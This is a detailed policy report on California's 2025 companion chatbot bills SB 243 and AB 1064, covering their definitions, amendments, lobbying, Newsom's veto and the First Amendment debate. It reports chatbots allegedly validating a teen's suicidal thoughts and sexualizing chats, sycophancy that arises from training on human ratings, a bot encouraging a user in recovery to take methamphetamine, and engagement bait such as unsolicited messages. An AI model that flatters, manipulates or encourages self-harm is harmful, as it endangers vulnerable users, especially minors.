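# California's 2025 fight over companion chatbots for minors: SB 243 and AB 1064

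## What companion chatbots are and why California set out to regulate them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a human and can sustain something like a relationship with its user, as a friend, romantic partner, mentor or confidant. Character.AI and Replika market their products this way. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can also come to serve as companions.

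In 2025 the California legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots and minors. Senate Bill 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required disclosures and a suicide protocol. Assembly Bill 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have gone much further by barring companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms listed in the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. In September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death.

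### How the products work

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Features such as a persona and memory make it feel like company. Users of Character.AI have made millions of bots, some imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 bill analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*. Memory lets a chatbot bring up what the user told it days earlier. Many of these systems also ask about the user's feelings unprompted, and some restart the conversation by sending notifications after the user has left.

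The same features account for the benefits. The Senate Judiciary Committee granted that such chatbots can ease loneliness and help people practice social skills. But in the findings that open AB 1064's final text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), legislators warned that a product that is always available and affirming leads children to bond with it faster than they would with a person. The bill cites no particular experiment for this finding.

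The evidence on the affirming part is better. Broadly, developers first train a model to imitate text. Then people rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained on their ratings can drift toward flattery, even where accuracy or safety calls for disagreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Governor's Veto* (2025), the California Assembly's analysis of AB 1064 after the veto, recounts how OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025, four days after release, because the chatbot had become too flattering.

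A later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), summarizes a Stanford study of AI sycophancy. On average, AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than answers from human volunteers online. After a single exchange with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they had been right. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. The study appeared in March 2026, too late for the 2025 debate, and its findings about quarrels may not apply to suicidal crises. A chatbot's memory of a user may make sycophancy more dangerous. In an earlier experiment that the California Assembly described, a chatbot with information about a fictional taxi driver's struggle to stay off methamphetamine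 encouraged him to take some.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Orlando that October. She alleged that the company intentionally designed its product to mimic human relationships, that the chatbot groomed her son and drew him into sexualized exchanges while he spoke openly of suicidal thoughts, and that all this contributed to his death. The case was still pending when the California Assembly wrote its post-veto analysis in October 2025. Late that month, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18.

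Adam Raine died by suicide in California in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that over several months their son became deeply dependent on ChatGPT, and that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information about methods. OpenAI responded with parental controls, including a notice to parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the family's claims as allegations.

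The second case changed the problem for lawmakers because Raine had been using the world's most popular general-purpose chatbot, while Setzer had been talking to a character on a service built for that purpose. A law aimed only at products sold as companions would not have covered the chatbot Raine used. On 5 September, less than two weeks after the Raine suit, the Senate amended AB 1064 to add a new definition of a companion chatbot and findings that cite both cases. One finding concerns safeguards that weaken over long conversations, which is directly relevant to a user who kept returning for months.

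The two complaints give only the plaintiffs' accounts and cannot establish how often such harm occurs. Supporters of the bills used surveys to show how many minors might be exposed.

### How many teenagers use them

The most quoted number came from a report by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that also sponsored AB 1064. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one a few times a month or more. The sample was 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Interviews ran from 30 April to 14 May 2025, with 719 respondents from a probability-based panel and 341 from a panel without random selection (EMARKETER, *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*, 2025).

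Respondents read a definition of AI companions before being asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" The definition described them as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal. It excluded homework helpers and assistants that just answer questions, but ChatGPT or Claude could count if someone used them as companions.

The lower figure comes from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the report when it wrote that roughly half of teens use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. The original statistic covered AI-powered chatbots in general, which the committee changed to companion chatbots. The number is also older than Common Sense Media's, because Ellison's office was relaying earlier research.

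The survey of companions produced a higher number than the survey of chatbots, even though companions are a subset of chatbots. Real growth in a fast-moving market may explain some of the gap, and confusion probably explains some of it too. Robb told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether teenagers had mixed up companions with tools like ChatGPT, though he thought the number of companion users was likely large anyway.

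A newer survey also suggests confusion. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 about chatbots of every kind, naming ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. It found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used one. So about the same share of teenagers had used any chatbot in 2026 as had supposedly used a companion a year earlier.

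About a third is a more reliable figure than 72%. In the 2025 survey, 33% of teenagers said they used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that ranges from conversation practice to romance. Only 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use. In the 2026 survey, 37% of the children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all children surveyed. The surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, so the two figures are similar partly by chance. But a third of American teenagers is millions of people, so the case for regulation doesn't depend on the 72% figure.

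### How a California bill becomes law

A bill starts in its author's house, either the Assembly or the Senate. Policy committees hear it first and can amend or stop it, and a bill that would cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee. The full house then votes, and the second house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and a two-thirds vote in each house overrides a veto. The Assembly passed AB 1064 by 59–12 on 2 June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it by 11–1 and 5–2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The Senate rewrote the bill on 5 September and passed it on 10 September, so the Assembly had to vote again on a much narrower version. The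 legislature did not override the governor's veto, and the Assembly struck the bill from its file on 22 January 2026, according to the tracking service FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

### Two definitions of the same product

AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot in nearly the same words as SB 243 until that September rewrite. The table paraphrases the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the final version of AB 1064.

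| | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human-like traits and being able to sustain a relationship across interactions | Generative AI that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of these: remembering past sessions and preferences to personalize the exchange; asking unprompted emotional questions; sustaining a dialogue on matters personal to the user |
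| Business and work tools | Exempt if used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance | Exempt if used solely for customer service or internal business purposes, or if solely designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance |
| Video game characters | Exempt if limited to the game and unable to discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other outside topics | No exemption |
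| Voice speakers | Exempt if stand-alone, with no sustained relationship and no output likely to elicit emotional responses | No exemption |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what the system is capable of, while AB 1064 defines it by what the system does. Bauer-Kahan took AB 1064's three-part test from New York, which had recently passed its own law on AI companions, so that companies would face similar rules in both states. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship and exempts tools "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. AB 1064 dropped "designed to" and changed "primarily" to "solely". These small edits greatly widened the definition, because OpenAI could plausibly argue that ChatGPT is primarily a productivity tool, but hardly that it is solely one. The California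 Assembly acknowledged this aim, writing that the definition covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship, including the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case.

A video game shopkeeper that runs on a language model but can talk only about swords and potions would fall outside both bills. SB 243 exempts it. AB 1064 has no exemption for games, but it would not cover the shopkeeper because the character never discusses anything personal to the player. If the shopkeeper could ask how school went, remember the answer and follow up the next day, both definitions would probably cover it.

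Similarly, a voice speaker that only sets timers and reads the weather is outside both definitions. SB 243's exemption for speakers adds little, because it covers only devices that do not sustain a relationship, and those would be unlikely to meet the main definition anyway. A speaker loses the exemption once its manufacturer installs a conversational model that remembers a child and asks about her mood. If it also talks with her about her life, it would meet AB 1064's three conditions too.

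The homework chatbot is harder to classify. With memory switched on, a tutor built on a general model is arguably capable of meeting social needs even if the student only asks about algebra, and SB 243 classifies bots by what they are capable of doing. The operator could point to the exemption for productivity and technical assistance, but that covers bots used *only* for such purposes, so a tutor may no longer qualify once a student starts confiding in it. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025), three lawyers at Crowell & Moring, warned that "study buddy" bots that support students emotionally and maintain an ongoing dialogue could count as companion chatbots.

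Memory satisfies only one of AB 1064's three conditions, so a tutoring chatbot that remembers a student but sticks to algebra would not be covered. It probably would be covered if it opened a session by asking whether she was still anxious about Friday's exam and then discussed her troubles at home. The bill doesn't specify how many such questions it takes, so operators would have to guess whether it covers products that minors commonly use. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 85% of children who use AI had used it for schoolwork, and they most often named ChatGPT as their main tool.

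## SB 243: disclosure, break reminders and a suicide protocol

Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, when Sewell Setzer's death was the best-known case. "Our children are not lab rats for tech companies," Padilla said, according to California Globe, and he called for protection from strategies that developers know to be addictive. The first version would have covered chatbot platforms that minors use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243) was introduced*. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging excessive use, to remind users that the chatbot was not human, and to report each year on suicidal users.

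### How the text changed

The early bill defined a chatbot as a "virtual character" that seemed to have its own personality. On 28 March Padilla replaced this with a broader definition based on meeting a user's social needs, as the versions of the bill published by the California Legislature show. He also replaced a duty to remind users "periodically" with a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. By then the duties covered users of all ages, and the bill included third-party audits and a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a public prosecutor.

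The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the auditors should be independent and that another agency might make better use of the reports than the Department of Health Care Services. The text of 3 July required independent auditors and sent the reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The Senate had already passed the bill 28–5. Three Assembly committees then approved the July text by 11–1, 9–1 and 13–1. On 4 September, six days before its final vote, the Assembly rewrote the bill.

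| | Text of 3 July | Final text, from 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use | No duty |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start and at least every three hours | For any user, if a reasonable person would be fooled; for known minors in every case, with reminders at least every three hours |
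| Crisis protocol | For responding to users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services | For preventing suicide and self-harm content, including the same referral |
| Sexual content | No duty | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |
| Annual report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator sent a crisis referral, plus its protocols; starts 1 July 2027 |
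| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Customer service and other business tools, some video game characters, some voice speakers |

Lawmakers removed the ban on unpredictable rewards on the same day as the audits. The ban was still in the bill on 20 August, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) summarized it, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* records no amendment between 3 July and 4 September. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics had praised the ban because unpredictable rewards can hold attention the way a slot machine does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a chatbot that sends an unsolicited "I miss you" to a user who has gone quiet.

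Few people seem to have noticed that the Assembly deleted the ban. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), lists several of the September cuts but not this one. A week after the deletion, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses was still printing an argument against the ban.

That argument came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Under strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content, the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. The foundation doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience. It had a point about adults, and the ban on "encouraging increased engagement" was so broad that it could have covered a companion that urged its user to practice Spanish every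 day. But the Assembly could have kept the ban for minors, as it did with the three-hour reminders. After it deleted the ban, those reminders were the only remaining duty that dealt with compulsive use.

TechNet, a technology trade group, and other business groups argued that audits and annual reports would be costly for general-purpose chatbots and would do little to reduce risk. The Assembly privacy committee replied in July that outside audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework". It added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal users, so they probably had the numbers for the reports. The committee's reply is a good answer on the reports, but it doesn't show that the audits would have been worth their cost.

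The final bill kept the reports but reduced what they must contain. In July the Assembly Committee on Judiciary had warned that the reports might amount to unconstitutional compelled speech, citing *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. Under the final bill, operators have to report only their protocols and the number of referral notices they issued. That is probably easier to defend in court, but the count is hard to interpret, because a high number could mean more suicidal users or better detection. The July version would also have revealed how often chatbots brought up suicide themselves, which is arguably what the public most needs to know.

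The official analyses don't explain why the Assembly cut so much. Fear of a lawsuit or a veto is a more plausible reason than a shortage of votes, since the stricter bill had already passed the Senate comfortably. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that in July Padilla himself raised possible constitutional problems and the risk that federal law would preempt the bill. The Assembly passed the narrower bill 59–1 on 10 September, with 20 members not voting. The Senate agreed to the changes 33–3 the next day.

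### What operators must do

As enacted, SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless they maintain a crisis protocol and publish its details on their websites. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a service such as a hotline or crisis text line. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

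An operator has three further duties when it "knows" that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours in a continuing interaction that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Finally, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last rule seems not to cover most sexual role-play in text, although sexualized conversation was central to Megan Garcia's complaint about her son's chatbot.

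The law doesn't say what counts as knowing that a user is a minor. A birth date on the account should be enough. It's less clear whether a chat message mentioning ninth grade is enough, since the operator's servers store the message but perhaps no employee has seen it. SB 243 doesn't require operators to ask users their age, and an operator that doesn't ask may avoid the extra duties. Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, complained that companies can easily ignore a standard based on actual knowledge.

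The September amendments created this problem. When TechNet objected in July that the bill would force companies to verify ages, the Assembly privacy committee could reply that every user would get the same disclosures. That was no longer true after the Assembly limited the regular reminders to minors.

Another 2025 law, AB 1043, may help from January 2027. It will require devices and app stores to ask users their age and make an age range available to app developers (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). A developer that receives this signal legally has "actual knowledge" of the age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. In January 2026 Padilla proposed a follow-up bill, SB 300, that would put the words "actual knowledge" into SB 243. This would match the wording of AB 1043, though it sounds like a weaker standard. The signal is only as accurate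 as the age someone typed in. The new Adam's Law goes further, requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to protect everyone as if they were minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

Under SB 243, a companion chatbot operator that knows a user is 15 must tell him that he is talking to AI. If he mentions self-harm, the operator must refer him to a crisis service, and its protocol must be designed to keep the chatbot from producing self-harm content. After three hours of conversation, the operator must remind him to take a break. He can ignore the reminder, and the next one isn't due for another three hours. The law doesn't say whether a pause in the conversation restarts the three-hour period.

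If the operator doesn't know a user's age, it must still provide crisis referrals and try to prevent self-harm content, but it doesn't have to remind the user to take breaks or apply the measures against sexual content. It has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, so a service that clearly labels its characters as AI may not have to give any further notice.

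The operator doesn't have to end the conversation, alert a parent or bring in a human in either case. The Assembly privacy committee wrote in July that the crisis protocol had to interrupt the conversation immediately, but the enacted text doesn't require that. How much the law protects a teenager who keeps talking after seeing a hotline number depends a lot on how courts read the duty to maintain a protocol "for preventing" harmful content. If having a written protocol is enough, the law adds little beyond the referral. If the protocol has to work reasonably well, operators would also have to make sure their safeguards keep working over long conversations.

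### When the law took effect and who can sue

The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, as Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* confirms. SB 243 gives no starting date for them, so they followed California's usual rule that laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. Only the annual reporting requirement starts later, on 1 July 2027. Each report covers referrals in the preceding calendar year, so the first ones should cover 2026. Some summaries, including the one by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, mistakenly give July 2027 as the effective date of the whole law.

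Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet warned that a glitch that delayed a single three-hour notice could expose a company to liability. The Assembly Judiciary Committee persuasively replied that a plaintiff must show concrete harm, so a missed notice alone wouldn't support a claim. A user who suffered a mental health crisis after the chatbot failed to give the required referral might have one.

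The same requirement limits how much the law can help families, because they must connect the injury to a particular violation. That would be difficult if, for example, the operator had left out a break reminder. The law firm Baker Botts describes the duties as procedural and the risk from private suits as "manageable". SB 243 gives the attorney general no specific enforcement power, though TechNet would have preferred the attorney general to be the only enforcer.

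No suits or enforcement actions under SB 243 appear to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026, the first such case by a state according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), but not under California's law. The lack of suits is weak evidence of compliance, because the law has been in effect for less than a year, the first reports aren't due yet, and families can sue without it, as the Setzer and Raine families did.

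### How the coalitions shifted

In April the bill's supporters included Common Sense Media, pediatricians and psychiatrists. Common Sense Media argued mainly that companies built companions to be addictive and that one-sided relationships with them could be especially harmful to children. By July Tech Oversight California and the Transparency Coalition, an AI policy nonprofit, had also joined. Megan Garcia appeared beside Padilla at a press conference on 8 July, which StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025) covered. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill.

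The September amendments split the bill's supporters. Tech Oversight withdrew its support, objecting to the new exemptions for games and speakers, the loss of audits, the weaker protections and the delay in reporting. Common Sense Media also withdrew. *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (Wong and Christopher, 2025) attributes both decisions to "industry-friendly exemptions". The Transparency Coalition kept supporting the bill and thanked Padilla when it passed.

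Industry groups also split. CCIA moved from opposition to support because, as CalMatters reported, it thought the amended bill would make children safer without an "overbroad ban on AI products". TechNet remained opposed because it still objected to private lawsuits and to a definition that covered general-purpose chatbots. It asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews would be meeting a user's "social needs".

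These positions were partly about AB 1064, which Common Sense Media was sponsoring and CCIA was lobbying against. Signing SB 243 would make it easier for the governor to veto the stricter bill, so Common Sense Media had a reason to call SB 243 weak and CCIA had a reason to call it sensible. Their statements are therefore not very good evidence of how much SB 243 would protect children.

### Was the bill hollowed out?

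Tech Oversight was right about much of what the amended bill had lost, though calling it "little more than value signaling" was too harsh. The final law does very little about the addictive design that Padilla originally attacked, and it does not require anyone outside the companies to check whether they comply.

The crisis protocol survived, however, and covers users of all ages. Its wording improved and now addresses what the chatbot produces as well as what the user says. The September amendments also added the weak rule on sexual content. The protocol probably changes least at the largest companies, which were already referring suicidal users to crisis services. It should matter more for smaller companion apps, since the Assembly Judiciary Committee found that many companion chatbots could not detect or respond to suicidal thoughts.

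New York had already regulated companion chatbots (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025), although Padilla's office promoted SB 243 as the first law of its kind in the nation. SB 243 added protections specifically for minors, which are the part of the law that depends on the operator knowing the user's age.

By January 2026 Padilla was calling SB 243 "a critical first step", in a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in its analysis of SB 300. SB 300 would require operators to prevent sexually explicit material for known minors, including text, whereas SB 243 requires only reasonable measures against images. The Senate passed SB 300 38–0. Padilla did follow up, so his description of SB 243 looks fair. TechNet, which had opposed SB 243 to the end, now defended that law's "reasonableness-based standards", objecting that SB 300 would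 replace them before anyone had seen how they worked.

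## AB 1064: the proposed ban for minors and Newsom's veto

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 on 20 February 2025, three weeks after SB 243, as a broad bill on AI and children. Its April version followed the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans the most dangerous uses. The governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each have appointed three members of a nine-member standards board. By January 2028, the board would have had to write rules for sorting children's AI products into four risk levels: prohibited, high, moderate and low.

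Prohibited products included systems that give children social scores or assess their emotions, and companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, manipulate a child into harmful behavior or cause a harmful attachment. Software that assesses or disciplines pupils counted as high risk. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a prohibited product would be treated as high risk instead if a child's health or safety required it, and concluded that "no AI product is truly banned". The final text was much narrower but had no such exception.

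### How the bill shrank

| | April text | May text, which the Assembly passed | Final text, from 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems that children are likely to use, or that companies use on them | Some companion chatbots, plus systems for social scoring, reading emotions, collecting biometric data and scraping children's faces | Companion chatbots only |
| Oversight | Standards board, risk levels, public registry, independent audits | No board or audits | No board or audits |
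| Which chatbots minors could not use | Those that could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause harmful attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behavior | Nearly the same | Those foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of conduct |
| Training AI on children's data | Only with consent | Only with consent | No rule |
| Enforcement | $25,000 per violation, and lawsuits by children who suffer harm | Same | Same |

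Cost was one reason for the cuts. The bill would originally have cost the state several million dollars, and the amendments reduced that to a few hundred thousand, according to *LEAD for Kids Act*, Common Sense Media's fact sheet for legislators. Industry Insider reported that the state's Department of Finance still objected in August that the budget had not allowed for the expense.

In July, Bauer-Kahan agreed to further cuts to the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee. After the September rewrite, the Senate passed it 31–6 and the Assembly concurred 60–8, a wider margin than its 59–12 vote in June. Assembly vote lists show that three members who had opposed the bill in June voted for the final version. Both final votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

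### The "foreseeably capable" test

The final text barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a minor unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed or credentialed professional directly supervising, or discouraging the child from seeking help
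- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of what the user believes or wants ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards above

SB 243 requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to take "reasonable measures" against sexual images. AB 1064 would have barred an operator from offering a chatbot to minors if it could foresee that the chatbot would sometimes encourage a 14-year-old to skip meals, however hard the operator had tried to fix the problem. The ban would have applied even if the chatbot had not yet harmed anyone, and the bill did not specify how likely the encouragement had to be.

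Until the end of 2026, the ban would have applied only where the operator had actual knowledge that a user was a minor. From 1 January 2027, it would have applied unless the operator had "reasonably determined" that the user was not a minor, so operators could no longer have avoided it by not asking users' ages. The rule came from a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds, which, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted, was being litigated.

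The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could sue for actual and punitive damages. The text in AGORA doesn't specify whether one violation means one chatbot, one child or one conversation. For a chatbot with a million teenage users in California, counting by child instead of by chatbot would raise the penalty from $25,000 to $25 billion.

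### Coalitions and money

Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and pediatricians, child psychiatrists and children's advocates supported it. By 22 September nearly 70 organizations, including the California Catholic Conference, wanted Newsom to sign it, more than double the number two weeks earlier, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office would have enforced the law, also backed it.

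CCIA led the opposition, together with the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that takes money from Google, Apple and Amazon. TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Innovators Network, a newer coalition of startups backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, also campaigned against the bill.

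Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reviewed state filings for the first half of 2025. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying the legislature, CCIA spent $60,000, and the American Innovators Network spent $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media spent over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California spent $1,500. These totals include lobbying on other bills. The American Innovators Network also bought more than $50,000 of online ads on California politics over three months, and over two dozen of its ads attacked AB 1064. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads against the bill, warning that teachers would be unable to prepare students for the future.

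The companies themselves spent far more than their trade groups. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in California in 2025, down from $10 million the year before, according to Route Fifty (2026). Meta spent nearly $5 million. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports that both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, and that both spent much more in the second half of the year. Bauer-Kahan said social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session alone. Daily Journal could not confirm the figure but thought she had a point. She also said this spending was why the bill never reached the governor's desk, but the bill did reach him, and he vetoed it.

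### Would it have banned chatbots for minors?

Opponents mainly argued, and Newsom agreed, that the bill amounted to a total ban. They said its definition covered general-purpose chatbots, and that no operator could show that such a chatbot was not foreseeably capable of the listed conduct. Operators would therefore have to shut minors out, they argued, even though minors need to learn to use AI.

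Supporters accepted that the definition covered ChatGPT, and after Adam Raine's death they wanted it to. The dispute was over which other products it covered. In a letter to Newsom, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), CCIA reasonably argued that nearly all chatbots remember context and will discuss personal matters if a user brings them up. It argued less convincingly that a chatbot asking whether a user needs anything is asking an "emotion-based" question, because a desire can count as an emotion. CCIA also objected to wording that the Senate had deleted two weeks earlier, such as a ban on products "intended to be used" by children.

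The bigger problem for CCIA is that the definition covered only chatbots with all three features: memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue. An operator could have escaped the bill by removing one of them for minors. Memory is the obvious one to remove, because an operator can switch it off between sessions. CCIA more or less conceded this when it wrote that most chatbots would meet the memory condition "unless explicitly configured to retain no context". Emotional questions would be harder to remove, since a language model may ask one even if nobody designed it to.

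Opponents made a stronger case that the test was impossible to pass. The test was whether a chatbot was "capable" of the listed harms, but supporters described it as a requirement to have safeguards. Common Sense Media's fact sheet says that minors could not use companion chatbots "unless they have guardrails", and the group's chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, said in StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* that companies could not give children products that "promoted" the listed harms. A company could comply with a law like that by building good safeguards and testing them. Safeguards would not make a chatbot incapable of harm, however, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and over millions of conversations some answers will be bad. The legislature itself found that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which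 would have made it hard for an operator to call such a failure unforeseeable.

A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, to mean what a competent operator would expect after proper testing. But companies could not have counted on that reading when deciding whether to admit minors.

The opponents gave two examples of the problem. In the first, a teenager asks for weight-loss tips and the chatbot gives ordinary advice about healthy eating, not knowing that she has an eating disorder. CCIA and its allies said the operator would be liable. That is doubtful, because sensible advice about meals does not "encourage" disordered eating in any normal sense of the word. A slightly different example supports their point. If the teenager said she had eaten nothing since yesterday and the chatbot praised her discipline, that would plainly be encouragement, and the operator would have had to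 show that it couldn't foresee its chatbot ever doing this.

The second example is a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa Claus is real. If the chatbot says yes, it arguably puts the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy, which the bill's validation clause prohibits. The chatbot could suggest asking a parent, but a model capable of that answer is also capable of saying yes. The clause as written covers this case, although nobody would expect the attorney general to sue over it, and the family couldn't sue without actual harm. The California Assembly's analysis summarized the clause as a rule against "excessive sycophancy", but the word "excessive" isn't in the bill. A 2026 draft of the successor bill limited the rule to "excessively sycophantic" responses.

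The Santa example also suggests that sycophancy was the hardest part of the test. It is a common result of how developers train chatbots, so in 2025 hardly any operator could honestly have said that its model was incapable of it. A companion chatbot that was capable of sycophancy would have failed even if it never discussed sex or self-harm.

Under AB 1064, operators could still have offered minors a version without memory, and big companies were already treating teenagers differently. Newsday (2025) reported that Meta had begun blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teens. Bauer-Kahan said after the veto that the bill would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*. She was right about tutors that stick to schoolwork. But a separate version costs money to build, and with penalties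 of $25,000 and no clear way to count violations, some operators might have found it cheaper to turn minors away.

No one disputed that young people should learn to use AI. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* lists learning among the benefits the bill was meant to preserve. The relevant question is whether students need a chatbot that remembers their troubles and asks how they feel. CCIA's best evidence was an experiment in which a chatbot talked with elementary school students about books, asked how they felt about the books and described simulated feelings of its own. The students valued the reading activity more than a control group did, but this doesn't show that they read any better. The bill probably wouldn't have covered a chatbot that only discussed books.

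The bill would therefore probably have kept minors from using ChatGPT in its usual form, with memory on, and nearly every product sold as a companion. Common Sense Media (2025) itself said in June that an earlier version "would ban AI companions for minors". But that is much narrower than a ban on AI chatbots in general.

### The First Amendment objection

Opponents also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court treated games as protected speech and found that the state's studies had not proved that the games cause harm. CCIA's *Floor Alert* said that AB 1064 would likewise interfere with minors' right to receive information because of "evidence-free moral concerns". CCIA's letter to Newsom added that the definition was unconstitutionally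 vague.

The Assembly privacy committee had replied to an earlier form of this objection in April. It did not decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. It called the bill's restrictions content-neutral, meaning they did not depend on the message, and compared the rule on therapy to existing rules against practicing without a license. It also cited *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling pornography to minors.

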